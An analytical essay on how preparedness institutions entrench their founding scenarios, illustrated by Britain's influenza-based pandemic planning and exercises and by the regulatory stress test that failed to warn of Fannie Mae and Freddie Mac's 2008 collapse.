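# Why preparedness institutions keep planning for the scenario they began with

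## Founding scenarios and the four mechanisms that preserve them

In 2019 the British government's risk assessment estimated that a worst-case influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and that an outbreak of any other emerging disease would kill 200. A coronavirus caused the pandemic that began the following year, and by June 2023 officials had recorded more than 225,000 British deaths involving it. Hallett (2024) gives these figures in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19 that she chairs, and concludes that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

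A *preparedness regime* is the set of laws, agencies, firms, plans, tests and budgets through which a society prepares for a class of disaster. The regime for pandemics includes health departments and vaccine makers, and the one for nuclear accidents includes reactor operators and their inspectors. Governments, AI companies and outside testers are now building one for advanced AI. A regime usually starts from a *founding scenario*, the imagined event that its designers built it to meet. *Entrenchment* occurs when a founding scenario persists because institutions depend on it, even though the evidence alone would no longer justify its place. An old scenario is not necessarily entrenched, because it may still be a good one. Hallett says that influenza was and remains the biggest predictable threat from a pathogen, and she finds it understandable that Britain put it first. She objects that planners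 in effect left out everything else.

### Why planners need a scenario

Planners need a specific scenario to decide what to stockpile. If a health department assumes that half the population will fall ill within a few months, it can work out how many hospital beds it will lack, what share of nurses will be at home sick and how many doses of a drug to buy. A finance ministry can cost the purchase, and hospitals can run drills to test whether they would cope. A different assumption leads to different purchases. If the disease spreads before symptoms appear, for instance, the department needs laboratories and contact tracers on a large scale, and extra beds cannot replace them.

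British planners set their requirements from a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Planners therefore never work out what would be needed for events they judge too improbable. Oliver Letwin, a former minister for government policy, told Hallett's inquiry that it was a mistake to stress likelihood, because a very unlikely event can still have a huge impact if it happens.

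American officials went through the same exercise on a larger scale after the attacks of September 2001, drafting fifteen National Planning Scenarios. According to a document from the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs, the aim was to use the smallest number of credible, severe events from which planners could derive a broad range of requirements. Two lists accompanied the scenarios, one of tasks that agencies should be able to perform and one of 36 areas of capability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System*. Using few scenarios saves a great deal of work but makes the choice of scenarios matter more. Ding's *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* reports that twelve of the fifteen concerned deliberate attacks and that the set was meant to be a basis for decisions about resources. A local planner who was more worried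 about floods or epidemics had at most three scenarios to work from.

People who write scenarios generally know they are not forecasting. *Practicing Uncertainty*, a study of preparedness exercises in Israel, quotes a planner on the event chosen for one of them: "This is not a prophecy, it's a decision." British officials attach a similar warning to the scenarios in the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), but such warnings are easily lost as scenarios are passed down. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to swine flu, recorded unease that readers might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction, and Hallett shares that unease. A few people choose a scenario for reasons that hold at the time, and their successors often inherit its numbers without learning those reasons.

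### The four mechanisms

Four mechanisms can preserve a founding scenario after the original reasons for it have weakened, and none of them requires anyone to be dishonest or lazy.

In *co-dependence*, an overseer needs the organization it oversees for money, information, access or staff, and that organization needs the overseer's approval. For example, the company operating an industrial plant holds the drawings and sensor data and employs most of the people who understand the machinery, so an inspector asks its engineers what could go wrong and works from their answers. This is sensible, because guessing without the data would produce worse rules. The company's managers have paid for equipment to handle the accident both sides agreed to plan for, and they want the certificate that lets them run the plant.

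Suppose a new finding points to a different accident. Accepting it would mean a rebuild and perhaps a shutdown for the managers. The inspector's agency would have to explain why it approved the plant, and might lose the goodwill it relies on for information. Both therefore have reason to stay with the old scenario, and each can cite the other's agreement as a sign that the scenario is sound. Such a relationship can lead to *regulatory capture*, in which regulation is steered toward the industry's interests and away from the public's. But co-dependence can keep the old scenario in place even when the inspector cares only about safety.

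The *reuse of a scenario in measures and exercises* starts when officials take the scenario from the existing assessment to design drills, scorecards and *stress tests* (calculations of whether an institution would survive a specified adverse scenario). This lets them compare this year's results with last year's and spares them the work of building a new scenario. Preparation can be substantial even so. *Practicing Uncertainty* reports that some units in Israel's annual national exercise start preparing more than five months ahead. Managers then train for what the drill will contain, and their scores improve. A minister who sees the scores may take readiness for one event as readiness in general. A drill on one scenario seldom exposes weaknesses specific to another, so the regime accumulates evidence about the event it already plans for and very little about the rest.

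Planning may also reduce vigilance. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for catastrophes that organisations had little hope of controlling. Electric utilities, for example, based their plans for nuclear accidents on blueprints that had worked for natural disasters, with which they had far more experience. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, observes that Clarke wavers between two views: that such plans leave daily practice unchanged, and that they make people less watchful because a plan seems to exist. Guillén suspects the second view is right but asks for better support, so the loss of vigilance is plausible but unproven.

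*Named-threat funding* is money that officials may spend only on a threat listed in advance. Legislators name the threat in the law because they want to know what they are buying, and because others can easily divert money from a general emergency fund. A manufacturer then builds a production line for a product that has one customer. After some years, taking the threat off the list would idle the factory and leave the stock without replacements, and the official in charge could not count on getting the same sum back for another purpose. A colleague who thinks another danger is more serious has no budget to study it, and so has little data to support the argument.

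USC Dornsife's *Disaster response expert explains why the U.S. wasn't more prepared* describes how fears of bioterrorism after 2001 led the U.S. federal government to build up botulism antitoxin and vaccines against anthrax and smallpox. Andrew Lakoff, the expert in the title, calls it a paradox of preparedness that planners must constantly prepare for events that may never happen and may well choose the wrong one. He is right that a bad match doesn't prove the decision was bad, since a country can buy anthrax vaccine for good reasons and then face a coronavirus. The funding becomes a mechanism of entrenchment only if it stays with the named threat after the case for funding that threat, relative to others, has weakened.

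The last mechanism is the *setting aside of outlier evidence*, meaning findings, near misses or warnings that do not fit the founding scenario. Analysts receive many odd reports, most of which lead nowhere. Hallett points out that closer surveillance for new infections brings more false alarms, which make people cynical about serious outbreaks. It is therefore reasonable for an analyst to wait for a second report, or for a manager to condense a dozen reports into a paragraph, but together these choices can weaken an accurate warning. *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi and based on an interview with a specialist in anticipating crises, says that early warnings are often accurate, but that officials along the chain filter them, soften them and bundle them with other data. It adds that close calls come to be treated as routine. This is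 one expert's judgement, with no count of how often it happens, though the steps are easy to recognise. Organisations have a form and an office for reports that fit the scenario, but may have no one responsible for the rest. Managers can even record a near miss that ends well as proof that the safeguards worked.

In practice the mechanisms overlap. A budget for one threat pays for exercises on that threat, and the agency then uses the results to defend the budget.

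### Telling entrenchment from priority-setting

A planning scenario can last a long time without being entrenched. In March 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* cited a reasonable worst case in which an unmitigated respiratory pandemic makes half the British population ill and kills 840,000 people. Those numbers are very close to the 2019 figures for influenza. Habit could explain the similarity, but half the population may also be a sensible assumption for any fast-spreading respiratory virus, and the strategy does tell planners that a future pandemic may spread by other routes. Three tests help distinguish these explanations, and a case should pass all of them before anyone calls it entrenchment.

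*Contrary evidence was available at the time.* This test guards against hindsight by admitting only evidence that existed before the disaster and pointed to a specific gap in the scenario. A general warning that surprises happen is not enough. Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* reported three experiments in which people who learned how an event had turned out came to see that outcome as having been relatively inevitable, a tendency Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". In the British case, Hallett cites earlier outbreaks of two other coronaviruses, SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012, and rejects some witnesses' view that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable contemplation. She also agrees with two of her expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably expect full preparation for an unknown pathogen on that scale, which is consistent with her finding that the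 possibility was foreseeable.

*Someone with authority received it.* Authority here means the power to change the scenario, the budget or the test. If a warning appeared only in a specialist journal, the regime may have been ignorant without being entrenched. But the filtering of outlier evidence can stop a warning before it reaches anyone with authority. The relevant person is then the last one who held the warning and had a duty to act on it or pass it up. It also matters what else that person had to deal with. Henriksen and Kaplan, writing about medical error investigations, caution that investigators who start from the known outcome tend to miss the uncertainty people faced and why their actions made sense to them.

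*Institutional dependence explains the response better than the evidence or the cost does.* This is by far the hardest of the tests, because it concerns motives and incentives that people seldom write down. "Better" here means more likely than not. Inquiries often fail to state such a standard. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* found that inquiries had judged seventeen killings predictable, but that none of the inquiries made clear what burden of proof it had applied. Useful signs include the reasons officials gave before the disaster, whether they ever costed the alternative, and how people outside the regime read the same evidence. If officials weighed a warning, costed the remedy and rejected it, they made a decision about priorities, even if events later proved them wrong.

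Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced Britain's risk assessments, from 2016 to 2020. She told Hallett's inquiry that using multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that the unit "did not realistically have the capacity". This explains the small number of scenarios fairly well, but it is a weaker explanation for why the scenario covering other emerging diseases was still set at 200 deaths in 2019. Raising that figure would not have required an extra scenario, although preparing for the larger outbreak would have cost money.

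### The evidence and the cases

Most evidence on entrenchment comes from inquiries held after disasters, which skews the picture because a regime whose founding scenario proved right rarely attracts an inquiry. Such a regime may have had the same close ties between regulator and industry, the same repeated drills and the same neglected reports. If so, the mechanisms are ordinary features of institutions and only sometimes do harm. Studying failures alone can show how a mechanism worked in a given case, but not how often it leads to disaster. Inquiries also serve purposes besides explanation. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that "lessons learned" reports often exist to prove that some authority has done something, and are not generally about the real causes. Social Science Space (2021) accused a parliamentary report on Britain's early handling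 of Covid-19 of relying on hindsight and overlooking fifty years of research on how organisations fail. For these reasons, an inquiry's dated documents and sworn testimony are more trustworthy than its conclusions about what would have happened otherwise.

Five older cases have enough records from before the event to apply the tests, and one mechanism stands out in each. They come from public health, finance, biodefence and nuclear power, so a quirk of one profession is unlikely to explain them all. They were chosen for clarity, so they don't show how common entrenchment is. Britain's pandemic planning best shows the reuse of a scenario in exercises. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large American mortgage companies, shows the same mechanism in a more rigid form, because the regulator wrote the scenario into a rule. The US medical stockpile illustrates named-threat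 funding, in this case for anthrax. Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, most clearly shows how an earlier warning was set aside. Fukushima, where a tsunami disabled a Japanese nuclear plant in 2011, best shows co-dependence between a regulator and its industry.

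## Britain's pandemic plans: exercises built on influenza

Before Covid-19, British risk assessments contained two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was an outbreak of any other emerging disease, which officials assumed would be small. Hallett compares the figures from three successive assessments, in which "casualties" means people who suffer harm short of death.

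| Assessment | Influenza deaths | Influenza casualties | Deaths from another emerging disease | Casualties from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In both 2016 and 2019, projected influenza deaths were exactly 2.5% of casualties. The extra 70,000 deaths in 2019 therefore seem to reflect a larger population figure rather than new evidence about influenza.

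The figure of 200 deaths rests on much less evidence. In February 2013 the health department's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advised that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department nevertheless built the scenario entirely on data from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Britain had one confirmed case of SARS, and that patient infected nobody else. Two hundred deaths may have been a fair worst case for a disease that behaved like SARS, but officials applied the figure to every new disease except influenza. Hallett calls this a significant error because it signalled to planners that no disease except influenza would spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

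Officials also calculated the two worst cases differently. They left countermeasures out of the influenza figure, reasoning that their effect would depend on the virus. For other diseases, the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. This difference in method explains part of the gap between the 820,000 deaths estimated for influenza and the 200 estimated for other diseases. The assessment contained no scenario for a new disease that spread too widely for a small team of contact tracers to control.

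### From the risk assessment to the strategy

The same influenza assumptions appear in the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*, which remained the only national pandemic strategy until 2026. Its planners expected half the population to develop symptoms. Of those people, up to 4% would need hospital care and 2.5% would die. According to Hallett, the planners aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks at the peak. They thought containing a new virus abroad or on arrival was almost certainly impossible, so they concentrated on managing the consequences.

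John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, traced this approach to the worst-case scenario, which was largely an epidemic without countermeasures. The strategy treated the resulting deaths as more or less inevitable. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He had been in charge of the strategy for about eighteen months before the pandemic and had not changed it. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed with the criticism but thought it sensible to have a plan in case everything else failed.

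Officials believed they could adapt the strategy to other respiratory diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The slogan was partly true. UK government (2026) notes that a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill supplied the initial framework for the Coronavirus Act 2020, although its powers proved insufficient. But ministers effectively abandoned the strategy early in the pandemic.

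Most of what Britain lacked in 2020 was capacity that planners had sized to the smaller scenario. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the inquiry that the agency planned for a few hundred cases, which it called "large scale", and never for mass testing or mass contact tracing. England's specialist centres for dangerous airborne infections routinely provided eight beds in total. Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 cited a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it but received only interim plans from two health agencies, and she is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

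### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

One exercise came fairly close to exposing this gap. In February 2016, health officials in London took part in Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. They also discussed using hotels for isolation and whether the government had the legal power to restrict people's movement. But 50 cases was well within the small worst case, so nobody had to work out what to do if there were more contacts than tracers could follow.

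Alice produced 12 actions, including developing a diagnostic test with a plan for expanding capacity, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department, which had commissioned the exercise, was responsible for allocating the actions but did not do so. Christopher Wormald, its most senior civil servant, said that the department had partially pursued some of them. Nobody completed the briefing on South Korea. The department suspended a separate study of quarantine methods in East Asia to free staff for other work, and had not resumed it by 2020.

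After MERS, South Korea added spare hospital beds for isolation and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it detected Covid-19 cases and isolated contagious people rapidly. Hallett takes this account largely from a witness statement by Jeremy Hunt, Britain's health secretary from 2012 to 2018, and it does not separate the effect of the laboratories from that of border controls or quarantine. South Korea had also recently been through a frightening outbreak, whereas Britain's most recent pandemic, the swine flu of 2009, was mild for most people and, in Hallett's view, left governments with a false sense of security. Still, Britain's health department conceded in September 2020 that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

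Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, was much larger. It involved more than 950 people from the health department, 12 other government departments, the health services, eight local resilience forums (partnerships of local public services) and six prisons. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. It began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, so participants could not try to stop the virus at the outset.

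Cygnus was a useful test of whether Britain could cope with severe influenza. Its report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". During the exercise, officials asked Hunt to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives. He refused, and officials later wrote new protocols for such decisions, a result that a written plan alone would probably not have produced.

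Hallett criticised Cygnus for considering only influenza and the one scenario given to participants. Nobody at the health department or Public Health England used its findings and Alice's together to ask how Britain might slow a new disease capable of causing a pandemic. She found no exercise in any of the four nations on a pandemic-scale outbreak other than influenza, so nobody had practised mass testing or a lockdown.

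At a meeting in February 2017 attended by Theresa May, then prime minister, a ministerial committee on civil emergencies agreed that the government should consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home. It also wanted influenza planning to draw on scenarios with different pandemic characteristics, and it asked officials to consider more radical ways of controlling transmission. The work went to a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but the board left all of these requests out of the work plan it drew up that April. The ministerial committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete.

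### Reassurance, groupthink and who set the questions

Meanwhile, ministers were hearing that Britain was well prepared. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, ranked the country second overall and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic and mitigating its spread. Hancock told the inquiry he had been assured that Britain was among the best-placed countries, and that he regarded the World Health Organization, which shared this view, as an authoritative source. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, said the index "proved a very poor indicator of outcomes" in the pandemic. It appeared too late to explain the decisions of 2016 and 2017, but a minister reading it in 2019 had less reason to question them. Hallett remarks that if anyone had asked what Britain was prepared *for*, the only answer would have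 been the 2011 strategy.

Many witnesses blamed *groupthink*, in which members of a group come to think about the same things in the same way. Hallett names one professional institute and nine people who did so, including Hunt and the former prime minister David Cameron. Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health structures, rejected the idea. Hallett concludes that groupthink was at least partly responsible, but notes that the word by itself only describes an outcome. Groupthink is a rather comfortable explanation for people who held office at the time, since it spreads the blame widely.

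Groupthink is not the whole explanation, because people did raise several alternatives. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Cameron in October 2013 that departments were using the risk assessment unevenly in decisions about prevention. He raised the point twice more in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". Participants in Exercise Alice wanted work on quarantine, and ministers asked about controlling transmission, but nobody carried these ideas through. Groupthink better explains the 200-death figure. Sally Davies, chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other kinds of pandemic in the strategy.

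The way the health department used its advisers helps explain that silence. Peter Horby, who chaired its advisory group on new respiratory viruses from 2018, said the department largely commissioned the content of meetings and did not encourage members to go beyond it. Wendy Barclay, another member, said set tasks filled the agenda and left no time for the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the vaccination committee, said that as far as he knew the department had never asked the committee about pandemics other than influenza, although its members had the expertise. Officials who already assumed a pandemic would be influenza chose the questions, so the advice they received was mostly about influenza and seemed to confirm their assumption.

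Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired the respiratory virus group before Horby, defended this arrangement. He thought a government committee should answer the brief it receives, and departments should write better briefs. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody checks the briefs, but Hallett found that no body coordinated scientific advice between emergencies.

In the officials' defence, experts across the Western world agreed with them that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat. From 2018, the Cabinet Office unit in charge of risk assessment, already short of capacity, also had to move staff to Operation Yellowhammer, the contingency plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Much of the work still unfinished in 2020 was for influenza, including plans for extra hospital and social care capacity. A regime devoted to influenza might at least have finished those plans,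 so part of the failure was neglect rather than entrenchment.

Lack of capacity explains why work was delayed better than it explains why plans focused so narrowly on influenza. The health department left the actions from Exercise Alice unassigned in 2016, and the readiness board omitted the ministers' requests in April 2017, both before planning for a no-deal Brexit reached its height. Some remedies also didn't require a new programme. Asking an existing committee one question about a pandemic coronavirus would have taken up some of its crowded agenda, but it would have required far less money than a laboratory network.

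This is a fairly strong case of entrenchment by the three tests, though it is weaker on the second. Contrary evidence was available from SARS and MERS, and in 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, to its list of research priorities. Officials with authority over the scenario had the committee's 2013 caveat and the findings of Exercise Alice. It is less clear how much reached ministers, and Hunt did not recall anyone advising him that the strategy needed an update. The third test is institutional dependence. The reuse of the influenza scenario in commissions, work plans and exercises explains the narrow planning better than cost does, but cost and competing emergencies probably explain most of the unfinished work.

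### Broader scenarios since the pandemic

The 2022 risk assessment introduced more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that it has since reorganised its planning around all pathogens with pandemic potential. In 2024 Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and publish a report within three months of each exercise. She also wanted outside critics, known as red teams, to challenge official plans. The government agreed to write a new pandemic strategy. In its June 2025 progress update to the inquiry, the UK government (2025) covered the recommendations on holding exercises and publishing their lessons. It marked as closed a recommendation for regular public reports on preparedness.

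Exercise Pegasus followed that autumn. Ministers announced it as the largest pandemic simulation in British history, with every government department taking part (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that the organisers planned to use feedback from 17 local resilience forums when designing the scenario. On three days in September and October, participants faced a novel enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The exercise covered the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation, so participants could practise the early response that Cygnus had skipped.

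The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) explains that officials deliberately chose an unfamiliar threat for Exercise Pegasus so that they would not simply rehearse the last pandemic. The choice of virus broke clearly with the earlier focus on influenza, but the exercise still used one disease, and the health department used the exercise to test a draft response plan for respiratory pandemics.

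Publication has been slower than Hallett wanted. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the final phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that the report would follow in the winter, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The report would then appear more than a year after the last of the three main exercise days. The government can argue that the exercise ends only with the recovery phase, and it did use early findings in its new strategy. Earlier exercises were more secretive. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, because another organisation took legal action, and did not learn that Alice had taken place until 2022.

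In March 2026 the UK government replaced the influenza strategy with one that covers five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. It gave the health department until March 2027 to draft an All Pandemic Hazards Bill, from which ministers could select powers to suit the disease. England's targets for stockpiling protective equipment now allow for spread by people without symptoms and for a range of diseases. But when the strategy appeared, officials had drafted only the respiratory response plan, which they intended to adapt for the other four routes during 2026. Their published review of evidence on measures such as isolation also covered only respiratory disease.

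The House of Lords National Resilience Committee has since criticised resilience planning more generally for being narrow in another way. *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, calls current plans largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time and do not consider that several could strike together or trigger one another.

The official worst case for a pandemic has changed much less than the exercise or the draft law. The new strategy assumes 1.34 million hospital cases and 840,000 deaths. Applying the upper assumptions of the 2011 influenza strategy to about 67 million people gives 1.34 million hospital cases and 837,500 deaths. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Officials appear to have broadened the scenario's name from influenza to respiratory disease while still using the influenza assumptions to calculate the figures.

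There are reasons to keep planning for a severe respiratory pandemic. The Cabinet Office says experts consider a respiratory pathogen the most likely cause of the next pandemic, judging by those that have emerged since 1900, and a severe scenario gives hospitals a demanding target. But HIV also emerged in that period, and a plan for half the population falling ill would have been poor preparation for it. A worst case that assumes no countermeasures also gives planners little help in deciding how much testing or contact tracing to buy, because it leaves out what those measures would achieve. *Introduction and principles* says governments should prepare for all five routes of transmission, but it estimates illness and deaths only for the respiratory route.

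## The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stress test: a scenario fixed in regulation

British officials could have changed their influenza scenario by writing a new risk assessment. The US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had less freedom because it had published its scenario and all the accompanying equations as a federal rule.

Congress chartered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support the mortgage market. They buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities, and promise to pay investors even if borrowers default. They also keep some mortgages as investments. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgage debt. Investors widely assumed that the government would rescue them if they got into trouble, so taxpayers were exposed too.

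A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the companies. It also set two requirements for their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose any. The first was a fixed minimum of 2.5% of the assets a company held plus 0.45% of the mortgages it only guaranteed. OFHEO had to derive the second from a stress test, and Congress wanted the rule by December 1994. This deadline was optimistic because the agency's first employee had started work only in June 1993 (Falcon 2002, *Oral Statement of the Honorable Armando Falcon, Jr*). OFHEO finished the rule in September 2001 and began enforcing it a year later.

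### How the test worked

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by the Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen, reconstructs the test and gives the fullest account of it.

OFHEO first looked for the worst regional losses on record. The law required it to consider loans made over at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the US population. It based the original scenario on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, 14.9% of which defaulted within ten years.

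The agency then built a statistical model of borrower behavior from a random 10% sample of loans that the two companies had bought and that were made between 1979 and 1997. The model estimated the chance that, in any given quarter, a borrower would default or pay the loan off early. The predictors included the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the probability that the house had become worth less than the debt. OFHEO adjusted the results to match the default rates in the four states.

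OFHEO assumed that house prices across the country would follow the path they had taken from 1984 to 1993 in a region made up of Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana. It ran the test twice, once with interest rates rising by up to six percentage points and once with them falling by up to six, and in both cases held rates at the new level for nine years.

Finally, OFHEO projected each company's income and losses over 40 quarters. A company needed enough capital to stay solvent throughout the worse of the two runs, plus 30% for management and operational failures. The calculation excluded any mortgages the company might buy or guarantee later.

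OFHEO (2002) announced the first results that June. Fannie Mae needed $20.2 billion in capital and had $26.3 billion, while Freddie Mac needed $5.7 billion and had $21.4 billion. Armando Falcon, the agency's director, called the test "a state-of-the-art capital standard". On their reported figures, both companies passed in all 24 quarters the rule was in force, up to June 2008. Corrected accounts later showed that Fannie Mae had fallen short of the flat minimum in 2002 and 2003. In September 2008 the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them, in a rescue that cost $187.5 billion.

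### Running the model again

Frame and colleagues wanted to know why the test had given no warning. They focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO's loan records were confidential, so they used a commercial database that identified loans belonging to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

They first ran these loans through OFHEO's published equations and compared the predicted defaults with the real ones. They used the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so the predictions did not depend on forecasting the crash. The model still predicted far too few defaults. The actual two-year default rate was about 2.0% on the figures for late 2007 and 2.5% on those for 2008, while the model's prediction was near 0.5% for both. Over the whole crisis, defaults were four to five times the predicted level.

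An error of that size can wipe out a thin layer of capital. Suppose a company guarantees $100 billion of mortgages and holds the minimum 0.45%, or $450 million. The model predicts that 0.5% of the loans by value, or $500 million, will default over two years. If the company loses 40% of the balance on each, it loses $200 million, which its capital covers. If defaults are instead 4.5 times the prediction, loans worth $2.25 billion default and the company loses $900 million, twice its capital. Guarantee fees, at the long-run average of 0.2% a year, would bring in about $400 million over the two years, but the company would still be about $50 million short.

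The error arose mainly because OFHEO never re-estimated the model, so the parameters in use in 2008 still described loans made before 1998. In the older data, a borrower with a loan worth more than 90% of the house was about four times as likely to default as one with a loan worth less than 60%. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. When the economists re-estimated the model every quarter, using only the previous seven years of data, they cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. Adding local unemployment and county-level house prices improved the forecasts further. Adding credit scores and records of borrowers' paperwork, which OFHEO had also left out, made little difference.

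They then ran the capital test itself under OFHEO's own scenario, with three versions of the model.

| Version of the model | When estimated losses first exceeded the 0.45% minimum | Estimated losses at the time of the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with extra predictors | near the end of 2007 | about 3.70% |

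Frame and colleagues describe this as a warning a year earlier, though the lead in their quarterly results is closer to nine months. Their reconstruction covers only the credit risk on one kind of mortgage, and it omits OFHEO's adjustments for the four states because the data needed to update them were unavailable. The original and updated models differ so much that these omissions probably don't change the conclusion.

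### How harsh the scenario should have been

House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in OFHEO's scenario and by 18% in the real crash. The milder scenario helps explain why the companies failed despite the test, but the economists argue that it does not show the test was badly designed. A regulator could always pick a scenario so extreme that a company able to survive it would never fail, but the cost of holding that much capital might exceed the benefit. Like OFHEO, the credit rating agencies and most investors missed the possibility of such a crash.

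The timing of the fall is harder to defend. OFHEO's scenario had prices rising by about 2% over the first ten quarters before they fell. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, but while prices are rising, an owner in difficulty can usually sell the house and repay the debt. The test therefore didn't expose new loans to falling prices when they were most likely to default. When the economists substituted the real price path, even OFHEO's original model showed losses above the minimum by the fourth quarter of 2007. The best version of the model did so in late 2006, about two years before the rescue, but nobody in 2006 could have known which price path to use.

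These repairs would not have fixed another weakness, which was that the test ignored future business. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so earlier tests could not have counted them. Even the improved versions implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the economists find implausible. CBO (2003), from the budget office of Congress, describes the omission as an assumption written into the 1992 law. Congress had also asked its auditors whether to change it, and GAO's *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002) advised against doing so because any forecast of new business would be "inherently speculative", which was a reasonable judgement at the time.

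An earlier warning might not have prevented the rescue either. To raise capital quickly in 2007, the companies would have had to issue shares, charge higher fees or guarantee fewer mortgages. Higher fees and fewer guarantees would have made mortgages scarcer just as house prices were falling.

### "Effectively zero"

Six months before OFHEO began enforcing the test, *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, 2002) concluded that the risk of default was "effectively zero" if the companies held enough capital to pass. Fannie Mae had commissioned the paper, and Joseph Stiglitz had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before.

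They reasoned that a company able to survive the scenario could fail only if something at least as bad happened, so its chance of failing could be no higher than the chance of the scenario. They simulated three million futures from interest-rate data going back to 1958. Starting from recent conditions, rates fell as sharply as the test assumed in 65 of those futures and rose as sharply in none. They put the chance of the full scenario below one in 500,000. On that basis, a government guarantee on $1 trillion of the companies' debt would have an expected cost of about $2 million.

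The scenario combined a large move in interest rates, lasting ten years, with heavy losses on mortgages. Requiring both made the scenario rarer but did not protect a company from a housing crash without an interest-rate shock. Stiglitz and colleagues had only annual figures on mortgage losses, starting in 1983, so they relied mainly on interest rates. They considered this cautious because leaving out the mortgage losses could only make the scenario look more likely. That is true, but their estimate could still understate the risk of insolvency, since a company could fail without the full scenario occurring. Guarantees on single-family mortgages accounted for $181 billion of the $232 billion in capital that the companies lost between 2008 and 2010.

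The paper warned that OFHEO's model might leave out something important, that regulators can miss problems, and that very rare events are hard to analyse. It treated the extra 30% of capital as protection against such errors, and added that the expected cost would still be modest even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. Its conclusion therefore depended on a sound model and effective enforcement. Such conditions are easily lost when a short phrase like "effectively zero" is quoted alone. Fannie Mae's foreword to the paper repeated the phrase but left out most of the conditions. Econlib (2009) reports that the company later removed the paper from its website.

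### Why nobody updated the model

In its June 2002 announcement, OFHEO said the rule would evolve with the market and with better methods of measurement. It also admitted that the model treated every mortgage as prime (a loan to a borrower with good credit) and called fixing this a priority. The original parameters were still in use six years later.

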